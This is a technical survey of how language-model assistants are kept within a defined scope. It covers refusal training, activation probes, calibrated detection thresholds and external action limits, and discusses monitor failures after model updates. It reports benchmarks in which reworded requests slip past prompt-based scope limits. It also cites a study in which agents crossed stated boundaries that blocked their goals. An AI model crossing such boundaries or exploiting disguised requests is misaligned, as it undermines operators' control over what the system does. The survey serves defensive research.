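Modern assistants rarely work from a fixed list of intents. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared ways to restrict a general model to certain tasks, given a set of requests to accept and a set to reject. They tested each method on new requests of both kinds and on kinds of request that were in neither set. These were the main methods:

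- **Instructions in the prompt.** A system prompt, the text that a developer puts before the conversation, names the permitted tasks and tells the model to refuse everything else.
- **Fine-tuning to refuse.** The model learns to produce the normal answer for accepted requests and "I cannot answer that" for rejected ones.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** The model learns from pairs of responses, with the normal answer preferred for accepted requests and the refusal for rejected ones.
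- **A probe.** It reads the activations, averaged over the words of the request at every layer, and decides whether to accept.
- **Circuit Breakers.** Training changes the activations on rejected requests so much that the model can no longer answer them normally.

Circuit Breakers, which other researchers had developed to block dangerous requests, minimises a loss with two parts. If $r$ stands for the original activations and $r'$ for the new ones, the loss for an accepted request $x_a$ and a rejected one $x_r$ is

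$$\alpha \, \lVert r(x_a) - r'(x_a) \rVert^2 + \beta \max\big(0, \cos(r(x_r), r'(x_r))\big)$$

The first part keeps the activations on accepted requests where they were. The second part is zero once the activations on a rejected request are at right angles to their original direction. The user may then get broken text instead of a polite refusal.

In one setting, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model had to accept six kinds of language task, such as summarising and judging the sentiment of a review. The reject set contained only maths problems and program execution, in which the model works out the result of a described function. The unseen tasks were question answering and general requests, such as asking for a recipe. A second setting swapped the accept and reject sets. The table shows the share of requests the model refused.

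| Method | Language tasks accepted: in scope | Unseen kinds | Maths and programs accepted: in scope | Unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

Every trained method refused at least 95% of new requests of the kinds in the reject set, so testing only on those kinds would have hidden nearly all the differences between methods. In the first setting, the fine-tuned model was worse at refusing unseen kinds of request than the model given only the prompt. It had apparently learned to refuse maths and programs rather than everything outside the six accepted tasks.

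The probe caught the most unseen requests in the first setting, but it also wrongly refused the most legitimate ones. If 100 of 1,000 requests were of an unseen, out-of-scope kind, then at the rates in the table the probe would catch 91 of them and wrongly refuse 171 of the 900 legitimate requests. Circuit Breakers would catch 79 and wrongly refuse 90, while fine-tuning would catch 28 and wrongly refuse 9. Raising the probe's threshold might give a better balance, but the table gives results for only one threshold. The results also varied widely between kinds of request, so small differences between methods mean little.

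Every method kept the system prompt. Circuit Breakers produced as many false refusals as the system prompt alone in both settings, and it left the model's behaviour on accepted requests almost unchanged, including its mistakes. Fine-tuning corrected those mistakes and nearly doubled the model's average score on the accepted language tasks.

Which method works best depends largely on how varied the reject set is. When Yunis and colleagues restricted models to sentiment analysis and added more kinds of request to the reject set, fine-tuning went from worse than Circuit Breakers to better. The number of examples mattered much less, as with outlier exposure for images. Most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples. Since varied requests are usually easy to collect, the researchers recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe. Circuit Breakers resisted adversarial prompts better, but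 small changes to its settings could ruin its performance.

### Generating the requests to reject

Before an assistant is released, its developers have no real user requests to learn from. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of system prompts and user requests, about half of them off-topic. They then trained small classifiers to read both texts and judge whether the request fits the prompt. Because the scope is part of the input, one classifier can work for many assistants without retraining. Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used the off-topic classifiers internally since September 2024.

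On synthetic requests held out from training, their best classifier had an AUROC of 99% and caught 99% of off-topic requests. GPT-4o caught 97% with only an instruction to refuse them. This contrasts with the weak results for prompting above, perhaps because GPT-4o is a stronger model and the synthetic off-topic requests were easy to recognise (some, for example, were for a Python program from a specialised assistant).

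The classifier that did best on synthetic data did worse on requests from other sources. Chua and colleagues paired harmful requests from three existing collections with random system prompts, which made nearly all of them off-topic. The classifier caught 74% to 83% of these requests. A second classifier, which had caught 95% of the synthetic off-topic requests, caught 86% to 99%. The collections contain almost no acceptable requests, so these results don't show how many legitimate users each classifier would have refused.

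Reject examples can also come from the in-scope data. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) combines a fast intent classifier with a language model. When the classifier is uncertain, the language model receives the few most likely intents and either picks one or labels the request out of scope. To train the language model to reject requests, the method pairs each training request with a list of intents that omits the correct one, and labels the pair out of scope. This needs no outside examples, but the reject examples contain only in-scope requests. The language model also never sees a request that the classifier confidently assigns to the wrong intent.

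Labelled reject examples don't always help. Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026) tested a detector with and without them on four datasets in *OpenAutoNLU*. The out-of-scope test requests and the labelled examples came from the same three sources: other intents in the same dataset, requests from another dataset, and gibberish. The table gives the F1 score for out-of-scope requests.

| | Banking77 | HWU64 | MASSIVE | SNIPS |
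|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labelled examples | 43% | 38% | 52% | 76% |
| With labelled examples | 36% | 28% | 47% | 78% |

This is surprising because training on outliers should help most under these conditions. However, the two versions probably scored requests differently, so the examples may not explain the result. Out-of-scope requests were also rare in these tests, about as common as a single large intent, so even a few false alarms would lower the F1 score considerably.

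### Learning only what is in scope

A detector that learns only from in-scope requests doesn't depend on anyone's choice of reject examples. Shaheen and Mendelson built one from the sparse autoencoders that Ferrando and colleagues used to find signs of familiar names. It follows a request through the layers of Gemma 2, an open language model:

1. At each layer, a sparse autoencoder describes the activations as a combination of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics.
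2. The method averages the features over the words of the request, discards those that are active on almost any text, and keeps the ten strongest.
3. From in-scope texts, it estimates how often each feature leads to each other feature at the next layer, as a share $p$ of all the transitions from the first feature.
4. It gives a new request a high score if its features follow one another in unusual ways.

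Ten features at each layer give 100 transitions between one layer and the next. The detector averages $-\log p$ over these 100, and then over all the layers. The value of $-\log p$ is 3.0 for a transition with a share of 5% and 9.2 for a share of 0.01%.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared this with a likelihood ratio. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on in-scope text and measured how much more probable a request became under the copy than under the original. It is the same idea as the likelihood ratio for DNA, with the original model as the background. These are the AUROCs for versions of Gemma 2 with two and nine billion parameters:

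| In-scope text | Out-of-scope text | Autoencoder, 2B | Autoencoder, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews and other datasets | 92–99% | 95–99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| One news topic | Three other news topics | 88–98% | 81–90% | 73–82% | 73–79% |
| Five intents (SNIPS) | Two other intents | 97% | 90% | 97% | 98% |
| 150 intents (CLINC150) | Other requests | 74% | 84% | 87% | 85% |

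Both methods recognised text from a different dataset almost perfectly. For near-OOD text, the autoencoder method was clearly better on news topics but worse on CLINC150, where the smaller model ranked about a quarter of pairs in the wrong order.

Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the failure on CLINC150 to features that are too coarse to distinguish 150 specific intents, so that different requests activate much the same features. This is probably part of the cause, but the likelihood ratio doesn't use those features and also stayed below 90%. The breadth of the scope may matter as well, because when the permitted requests range from banking to cooking, a new request usually resembles one of them. The researchers also suggest that the larger model did better on CLINC150 because it can represent more, but it did worse on the news topics and on SNIPS.

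Some of the apparent errors on news were reasonable. With business news in scope, the technology articles that the detector scored as most familiar were about company earnings, including one on a smaller quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway. A bank's assistant will also receive some requests that the bank's staff would disagree about whether to treat as in scope, and no detector can settle where that boundary should be.

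Other researchers use the same approach to catch harmful requests. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, modelled about 40,000 acceptable prompts using nearest-neighbour statistics from three text-embedding models. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive messages in one collection, their detector wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable prompts, compared with 75% for the best existing safety model. The acceptable prompts were instructions to an assistant, while the offensive messages came from other datasets with their own style. The detector may have partly learned to tell the datasets apart, as Lee and Kang found with images.

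A trained classifier can also be combined with a model of familiar inputs. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained classifiers to recognise unsafe conversations, but left seven kinds of failure out of the training data. At a low rate of false alarms, a classifier caught 39% of these failures on average. This rose to 45% when the system also flagged conversations with an unusual Mahalanobis distance or improbable wording, a larger gain than from using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. Detecting unsafe conversations is related to scope detection but not the same task, and the system still missed most of the failures, but a scope detector could combine the two signals in the same way.

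### Requests reworded to look in scope

People sometimes phrase an out-of-scope request so that it seems in scope. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models decline such requests when only a system prompt defines their scope. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a scheduler of medical appointments. Each prompt described the assistant's job, what it may and may not do, and how to decline. They took out-of-scope questions from a multiple-choice exam benchmark and used them both in their original form and after another language model had reworded them to resemble the assistant's normal work while keeping their content.

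| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain out-of-scope questions declined | Reworded questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
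| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

The first four models have open weights, and the others are closed. Qwen-3 followed its instructions almost perfectly on plain questions but answered most of the disguised ones, and GPT-5 answered more than a third of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 still declined at least 95% of the disguised questions, so the weakness isn't inherent in prompting. Claude 3.5 Haiku did better on the disguised questions than on the plain ones, and the paper doesn't explain why.

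Deliberately disguised requests differ from ordinary near-OOD requests. A customer who asks a bank's assistant for advice on a tax return isn't trying to mislead it, and the request is near the boundary because of its subject. In OffTopicEval, the subject stays far from the assistant's job and only the presentation changes. The plain questions are easy to recognize as out of scope, since few customers send a bank multiple-choice exam questions. The benchmark therefore tests far-OOD and disguised requests, but not natural borderline requests like those in CLINC150, so 28.7% is not an estimate of how often Qwen-3 would decline those.

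Many of the models could follow their instructions when reminded of them. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each question to go back to the system prompt, Llama-3.3 declined 85% of reworded questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of in-scope ones. The same reminder cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of in-scope questions from 97% to 57%, so a reminder needs to be tested on each model.

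Answering one disguised question could also weaken a model's later refusals. After Llama-3.3 did so as a human resources assistant, the share of plain out-of-scope questions it declined fell from 99.6% to 53%. Testing each question in a fresh conversation would miss this effect. A separate classifier that reads only the latest request would not be affected, though it could misjudge requests that depend on earlier messages.

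Step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects. Qwen-3 32B declined 97% of plain out-of-scope questions without it and 38% with it. Most of the smaller Qwen-3 models also got worse, in line with the drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found after reasoning training. But Qwen-3 30B improved from 82% to more than 99% on plain questions and from 24% to 93% on reworded ones.

Another option is to change the model's activations while it runs. *Steering to Say No* (2026) restricted vision-language models to particular school and university subjects. Describing the role in the prompt produced almost no refusals in some settings, and fine-tuning on 200 examples gave uneven results. Adding a learned direction to the activations beat fine-tuning in 41 of 48 settings. Lei and colleagues also tried changing activations in three small models, and the harmonic mean of the models' acceptance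 and refusal rates rose by 3 to 17 points.

### Agents with stated limits

OffTopicEval tested models from 2025 or earlier, most of which developers have since replaced. Tests from late 2026 mostly concern *agents*, which carry out tasks through actions such as editing files. An agent's scope limits what it may do as well as which questions it may answer.

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks each. With the original requests, the agents made unauthorised changes in 13 to 54 tasks each. When the researchers added a statement of the scope to each request, the agents made none. Many of the original errors therefore seem to have come from unclear requests.

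Agents sometimes cross a clearly stated boundary when it blocks their goal. *ScopeBench* (2026) ran 30 tasks with and without a stated boundary. Agents broke the boundary in 13% to 66% of the runs that had one, depending on the model, and their capability did not determine how well they kept to it. A detector that checks only the user's first request would miss these violations, because the request was in scope and the agent left its scope while carrying it out.

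Simpler systems still commonly use a separate scope check before the model answers. The *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), which helps scientists submit protein structures to a public database, first uses a language model to check whether a message is on-topic. It accepts questions about structural biology and rejects sales pitches and job applications. The rejected messages are mostly far-OOD, which scope detectors handle best.

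### Which findings from image classifiers carry over

Near-OOD inputs are harder to detect than far-OOD ones in text too, and training a detector on out-of-scope examples mostly helps it recognize similar inputs. Activations also contain information about scope that the model's output doesn't reflect, which is why a probe could catch requests that the same model answered. Narrow training can damage this information. Ganguly and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained language models group texts clearly by domain, and that fine-tuning for a task splits these groups, leaving unfamiliar texts between the fragments, where they are harder to detect. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes a similar loss in image classifiers.

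The finding that low confidence helps detect out-of-scope inputs applies only to the confidence of classifiers that choose among in-scope categories, not to a general model's confidence in its answer.

Developers can also describe the boundary to a language model in words, which they can't do with most image classifiers. CLIP gained a lot from being given the names of the unknown classes, but someone had to know those names. An instruction to help only with bank accounts and cards excludes poems, programs and requests that nobody has thought of yet. The model still has to apply the instruction correctly, and a user can word a request to make that harder, whereas the foxes in an image benchmark were not chosen to look like dogs.

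## Can a scope detector's error rate be guaranteed after deployment?

A scope detector's error rate can be guaranteed only in part. A deployer can limit the share of in-scope requests that the detector wrongly flags, as long as future in-scope requests resemble the ones used to set its threshold. The deployer can't set a similar limit on the share of out-of-scope requests it misses, because nobody has a representative sample of the out-of-scope requests that users will send. A change in the traffic or in the underlying model can also push the false-alarm rate above its limit, so a deployed assistant needs some protection that doesn't depend on the detector.

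### Setting a threshold on held-out requests

The usual method starts from a *calibration set*, which here means in-scope requests that played no part in training the detector. Suppose the bank has 999 of them, and the detector gives lower scores to less familiar requests. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, convert the score $s(x)$ of a new request into a *conformal p-value*:

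$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the calibration requests. If 29 of the 999 score no higher than the new request, the new request's p-value is 30/1000, or 3%. A detector that flags every request with a p-value of 5% or less will wrongly flag at most 5% of in-scope requests on average.

This follows from ranking all 1,000 requests by score. If the new request comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the lowest 50. The argument works for any detector, however bad, but it requires the new request and the calibration requests to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new group of customers with different habits would break this assumption.

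The 5% is also only an average over all the calibration sets that the bank might have collected, and the bank has only one. About one deployer in ten would have a true false-alarm rate above 8% with 99 calibration requests, or above 5.9% with 999. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises earlier detection methods for offering only the average guarantee.

A slightly stricter cutoff gives a stronger guarantee. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for a cutoff that keeps the false-alarm rate below a target with a chosen probability. With 999 calibration requests, flagging only requests with p-values up to 4.1% keeps the true false-alarm rate at or below 5% for at least nine deployers in ten.

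### Most flags can still be wrong

When out-of-scope requests are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even if its false-alarm rate is only 5%. Suppose the assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are out of scope. Its detector accepts 95% of in-scope requests and catches 60% of the others, about what fine-tuned classifiers managed on CLINC150. It wrongly flags 4,950 in-scope requests and correctly flags 600 out-of-scope ones, so only 11% of its 5,550 flags are right. It also misses the other 400 out-of-scope requests.

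The same detector gives very different results when the share of out-of-scope requests changes:

| Out-of-scope requests per 100,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | Missed | Out-of-scope share of accepted requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,055 | 1% | 40 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 5,550 | 11% | 400 | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 10,500 | 57% | 4,000 | 4.5% |
| 30,000 | 21,500 | 84% | 12,000 | 15% |

Bates and colleagues prove that a standard procedure can instead limit the expected share of wrong flags in a batch, whatever the share of out-of-scope requests. The procedure makes the cutoff stricter when few requests have very low p-values. To flag 600 of the 100,000 requests with at most 10% of the flags expected to be wrong, each of the 600 would need a p-value of 0.06% or less. Many of the out-of-scope requests that the detector catches at a 5% cutoff probably have p-values above 0.06%, so the bank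 would get fewer false alarms but miss more out-of-scope requests.

### Why misses have no such limit

The rank argument requires a sample of the requests whose error rate it limits. The bank has plenty of in-scope requests, but to limit misses it would need out-of-scope requests that are exchangeable with future ones.

The limit on false alarms doesn't limit how many out-of-scope requests the detector misses. A detector that flagged 5% of requests at random would meet a 5% limit exactly and miss 95% of out-of-scope requests. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) makes the same point about proven limits on false alarms when detecting unsafe requests.

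Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) show in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* how much misses can vary under the same limit. They monitored a language model as it solved maths problems, with thresholds that limited false alarms on correct solutions. At a limit of about 30%, monitors that used a separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while monitors that used the solver's own token probabilities caught about half.

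Schirmer and colleagues can also limit missed detections, but only with labelled failures that are exchangeable with those in deployment. The bank could collect poems and Python programs and limit how often the detector misses those. If customers then mostly ask for tax advice, the limit no longer applies. In the worst case, the detector accepts every out-of-scope request. Any limit on misses therefore requires an assumption about which out-of-scope requests will arrive, as the impossibility results of Fang and colleagues also imply.

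Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found assumptions under which unlabelled traffic is enough. The out-of-scope requests must keep coming from one fixed distribution, and the deployer must know an upper limit on their share of the traffic, $\alpha$. If the detector accepts a share $A_{\text{in}}$ of in-scope requests and $A_{\text{all}}$ of all requests, then

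$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{A_{\text{all}} - (1-\alpha) A_{\text{in}}}{\alpha}$$

In the bank's example, $\alpha$ is 1%, and the detector accepts 95% of in-scope requests and 94.45% of all requests. The formula gives a miss rate of $(0.9445 - 0.99 \times 0.95)/0.01 = 40\%$, which is correct. But dividing by a small $\alpha$ magnifies any error in the acceptance rates. If the calibration sample had given an in-scope acceptance rate of 95.2%, the estimated miss rate would have been 20%.

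This is why the method can need very large samples. It uses two samples of requests, one in-scope and one mixed. When 1% of the traffic is out of scope, the theorem requires about 35 million requests in each sample to come within five points of the intended detection rate with 95% confidence. At 20%, it requires about 71,000. Liu and colleagues found that these numbers are higher than necessary. In a test on synthetic data with 10,000 examples per sample and 1% of the mixed sample unfamiliar, the method caught 93% of the unfamiliar examples on average, against a target of 98%.

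Overestimating $\alpha$ is safe for the miss rate but can raise the false-alarm rate. In the researchers' experiments, overestimates of at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by between 1 and 34 points. The researchers also say that such a guarantee makes no sense against adversaries. A user who rewords requests until one gets through is not drawing them from a fixed distribution.

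### Limiting errors among accepted requests

A *selective-prediction* guarantee limits the error rate among the requests a system answers. To get this guarantee, the deployer labels a sample of real traffic and picks the loosest threshold that keeps an upper confidence bound on that error rate within a chosen maximum.

The observed error rate is not a safe substitute for an upper limit on the true rate. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested this substitution with 200 calibration examples and a 5% error budget. The true error rate exceeded the budget in 49% to 73% of synthetic trials. With a proper upper limit, even a detector that makes no mistakes needs 149 accepted examples in their setting to certify a 5% budget and 73 to certify a 10% budget.

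Separate guarantees for different services need far more labels. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many accepted examples give an 80% chance of certifying that at most 10% of answers are wrong:

| Guarantees | True error rate | Labelled examples for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

A bank with fifty services would need 22,500 labels in the second case and about 670,000 in the third.

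Unlike a limit on false alarms, these guarantees also depend on the share of requests that are out of scope. In the earlier table, the accepted traffic is 0.4% out of scope in one row and 15% in another, with the same detector. Priye and colleagues measured the effect with intent classifiers on CLINC150, with a target of handling at least 90% of accepted requests correctly. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the traffic and the thresholds stayed the same, only 75.3% of accepted requests were handled correctly.

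If only the mix of requests has changed, the deployer can reweight the calibration examples to match it. For example, if the out-of-scope share rises from 6.25% to 30%, each out-of-scope example should count 4.8 times as much. With exact weights, precision recovered to 93.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. With weights estimated from the traffic, the system answered 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

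Reweighting can't help when the right response to a familiar request changes, such as when the bank drops a service. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning some confident correct answers into errors. When they changed 5%, fresh labels restored precision to 91.3%, and the system answered 51.7% of requests. When they changed 10%, they could not certify any threshold, so the system would have had to decline every request.

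Smaller changes are hard to detect. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes (requests that passed the monitor) only 11.3% of the time. If it labelled 100 of those requests, the change would have added only two or three errors to the sample.

New kinds of input can also break the guarantee. Zhou and Wang calibrated a detector of AI-generated images on real photographs and the output of four image generators, then tested it on three other generators. They set a 20% error limit. The error rate at the certified threshold never exceeded that limit when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, but always did when the test included all three. A scope detector would have the same problem if its calibration data were full of poems and customers began to send tax questions.

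Another approach is to set a separate threshold for each known group and use the strictest. In a simulation with a 10% budget, this reduced the share of trials that exceeded the budget from 27% to 1%, but it also reduced the share of inputs the system accepted from 62% to 2%.

### When the model underneath changes

A detector that reads a language model's activations can fail after an update to that model, even if the requests stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set their thresholds to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later version without changing the probes or thresholds. The study did not test scope detectors, but one that reads activations would face the same risk.

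Switching from the base Mistral-7B model to its instruction-following version raised the probe's false-alarm rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, but lowered its AUROC only from 91.7% to 91.1%. In the bank's example, that increase in false alarms would mean about 15,000 wrongly flagged requests instead of 1,000. Another Mistral update cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell by less than half a point.

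AUROC does not reveal these failures because it depends only on the order of the scores. An update that shifts every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but can move many requests across the threshold.

False alarms at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first part of the study, where most updates turned a base model into an instruction-following one. In the second part, where most updated models already followed instructions, they doubled in two of nine tests and fell by more than half in one. The two parts also used different data and input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

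Shire and Kim corrected the false-alarm rate after model updates without new labels. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold, which brought the rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests in the first part. This method controls only false alarms. After the base-to-instruct update, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 39.6% before the update, and a deployer would need labelled harmful prompts to detect that drop.

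A separate classifier that reads only the text of a request avoids the problem, because its weights don't change when the assistant's model does.

### Limits and checks outside the detector

The bank can limit its assistant to a fixed list of actions, such as showing a balance or moving up to $500 between a customer's own accounts, and have ordinary software reject everything else. If that software works correctly, the assistant can't close an account, whatever the detector accepts and however a user words the request. This is the only protection here that doesn't depend on what the traffic looks like. The boundaries in ScopeBench, by contrast, were stated but not enforced, and agents crossed them.

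A list of permitted functions restricts the assistant's actions but not its text, so it could still write a poem or give bad tax advice. It could also misuse a permitted function, for example by moving the wrong amount. The main drawback is that a legitimate action missing from the list fails for every customer until someone adds it. Staff also have to maintain the list as services change.

A learned gate would be more flexible, but it can leave much more work for people. Priye and colleagues tested one that controlled which function calls from a 14-billion-parameter model were carried out. It could certify all the calls at a precision of 70%, but only 17% at 90%.

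**Human review of flags.** A reviewer can put a wrongly flagged request back in the queue, so the customer gets a delayed answer instead of a refusal. If each flag takes a minute to review, the 5,550 flags in the bank's example would take 93 hours, or about nine minutes for each out-of-scope request caught. An update like the one to Mistral could multiply this workload without warning. Review doesn't help with the 400 missed requests, because they are never flagged.

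**Sampling accepted requests.** Reviewers can find misses by reading a random sample of the 94,450 requests that the detector accepted. This measures the miss rate on actual traffic without any assumption about what kinds of out-of-scope request it contains. The difficulty is that only 0.4% of accepted requests are misses:

| Accepted requests read | Time at one minute each | Misses found, if typical | 95% range for total misses | Implied share caught |
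|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 4 | 100 to 960 | 38% to 85% |
| 10,000 | 167 hours | 42 | 290 to 540 | 53% to 68% |

The smaller sample can't distinguish a good detector from a poor one. Even the larger sample covers only past traffic, and the assistant has already answered the out-of-scope requests found in it.

Privacy rules may forbid this kind of reading. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) note in *CorrectGuard* that some services bar people, and sometimes other models, from inspecting what users send. As a substitute, they tested having another model judge whether a safety filter's decisions were right, using labelled examples from other datasets. For the weakest of three filters, GPT-5.4's judgments were correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for assuming the filter was always right.

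For another filter, however, using the judgments was better than simply trusting the filter on only six of 13 datasets. When a small classifier worked from scrambled fingerprints of the text, its accuracy ranged from half a point below to three points above the accuracy from trusting the filter. A learned judge can therefore extend a sample that people have read, but it is also vulnerable to unfamiliar requests.

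To keep the limit on false alarms valid, the bank needs to label a fresh calibration set whenever its customers or services change. Confirming that 1,000 recent requests are in scope would take about 17 hours at the same rate. Labels for out-of-scope requests would take much longer to collect, because reviewers would have to read about 10,000 random requests to find 100 if 1% are out of scope. A fixed schedule leaves gaps between rounds, so the bank should also relabel after launching a service or seeing a jump in flags. Even then, a threshold that catches most of last quarter's out-of-scope requests may miss the kinds that arrive next quarter.
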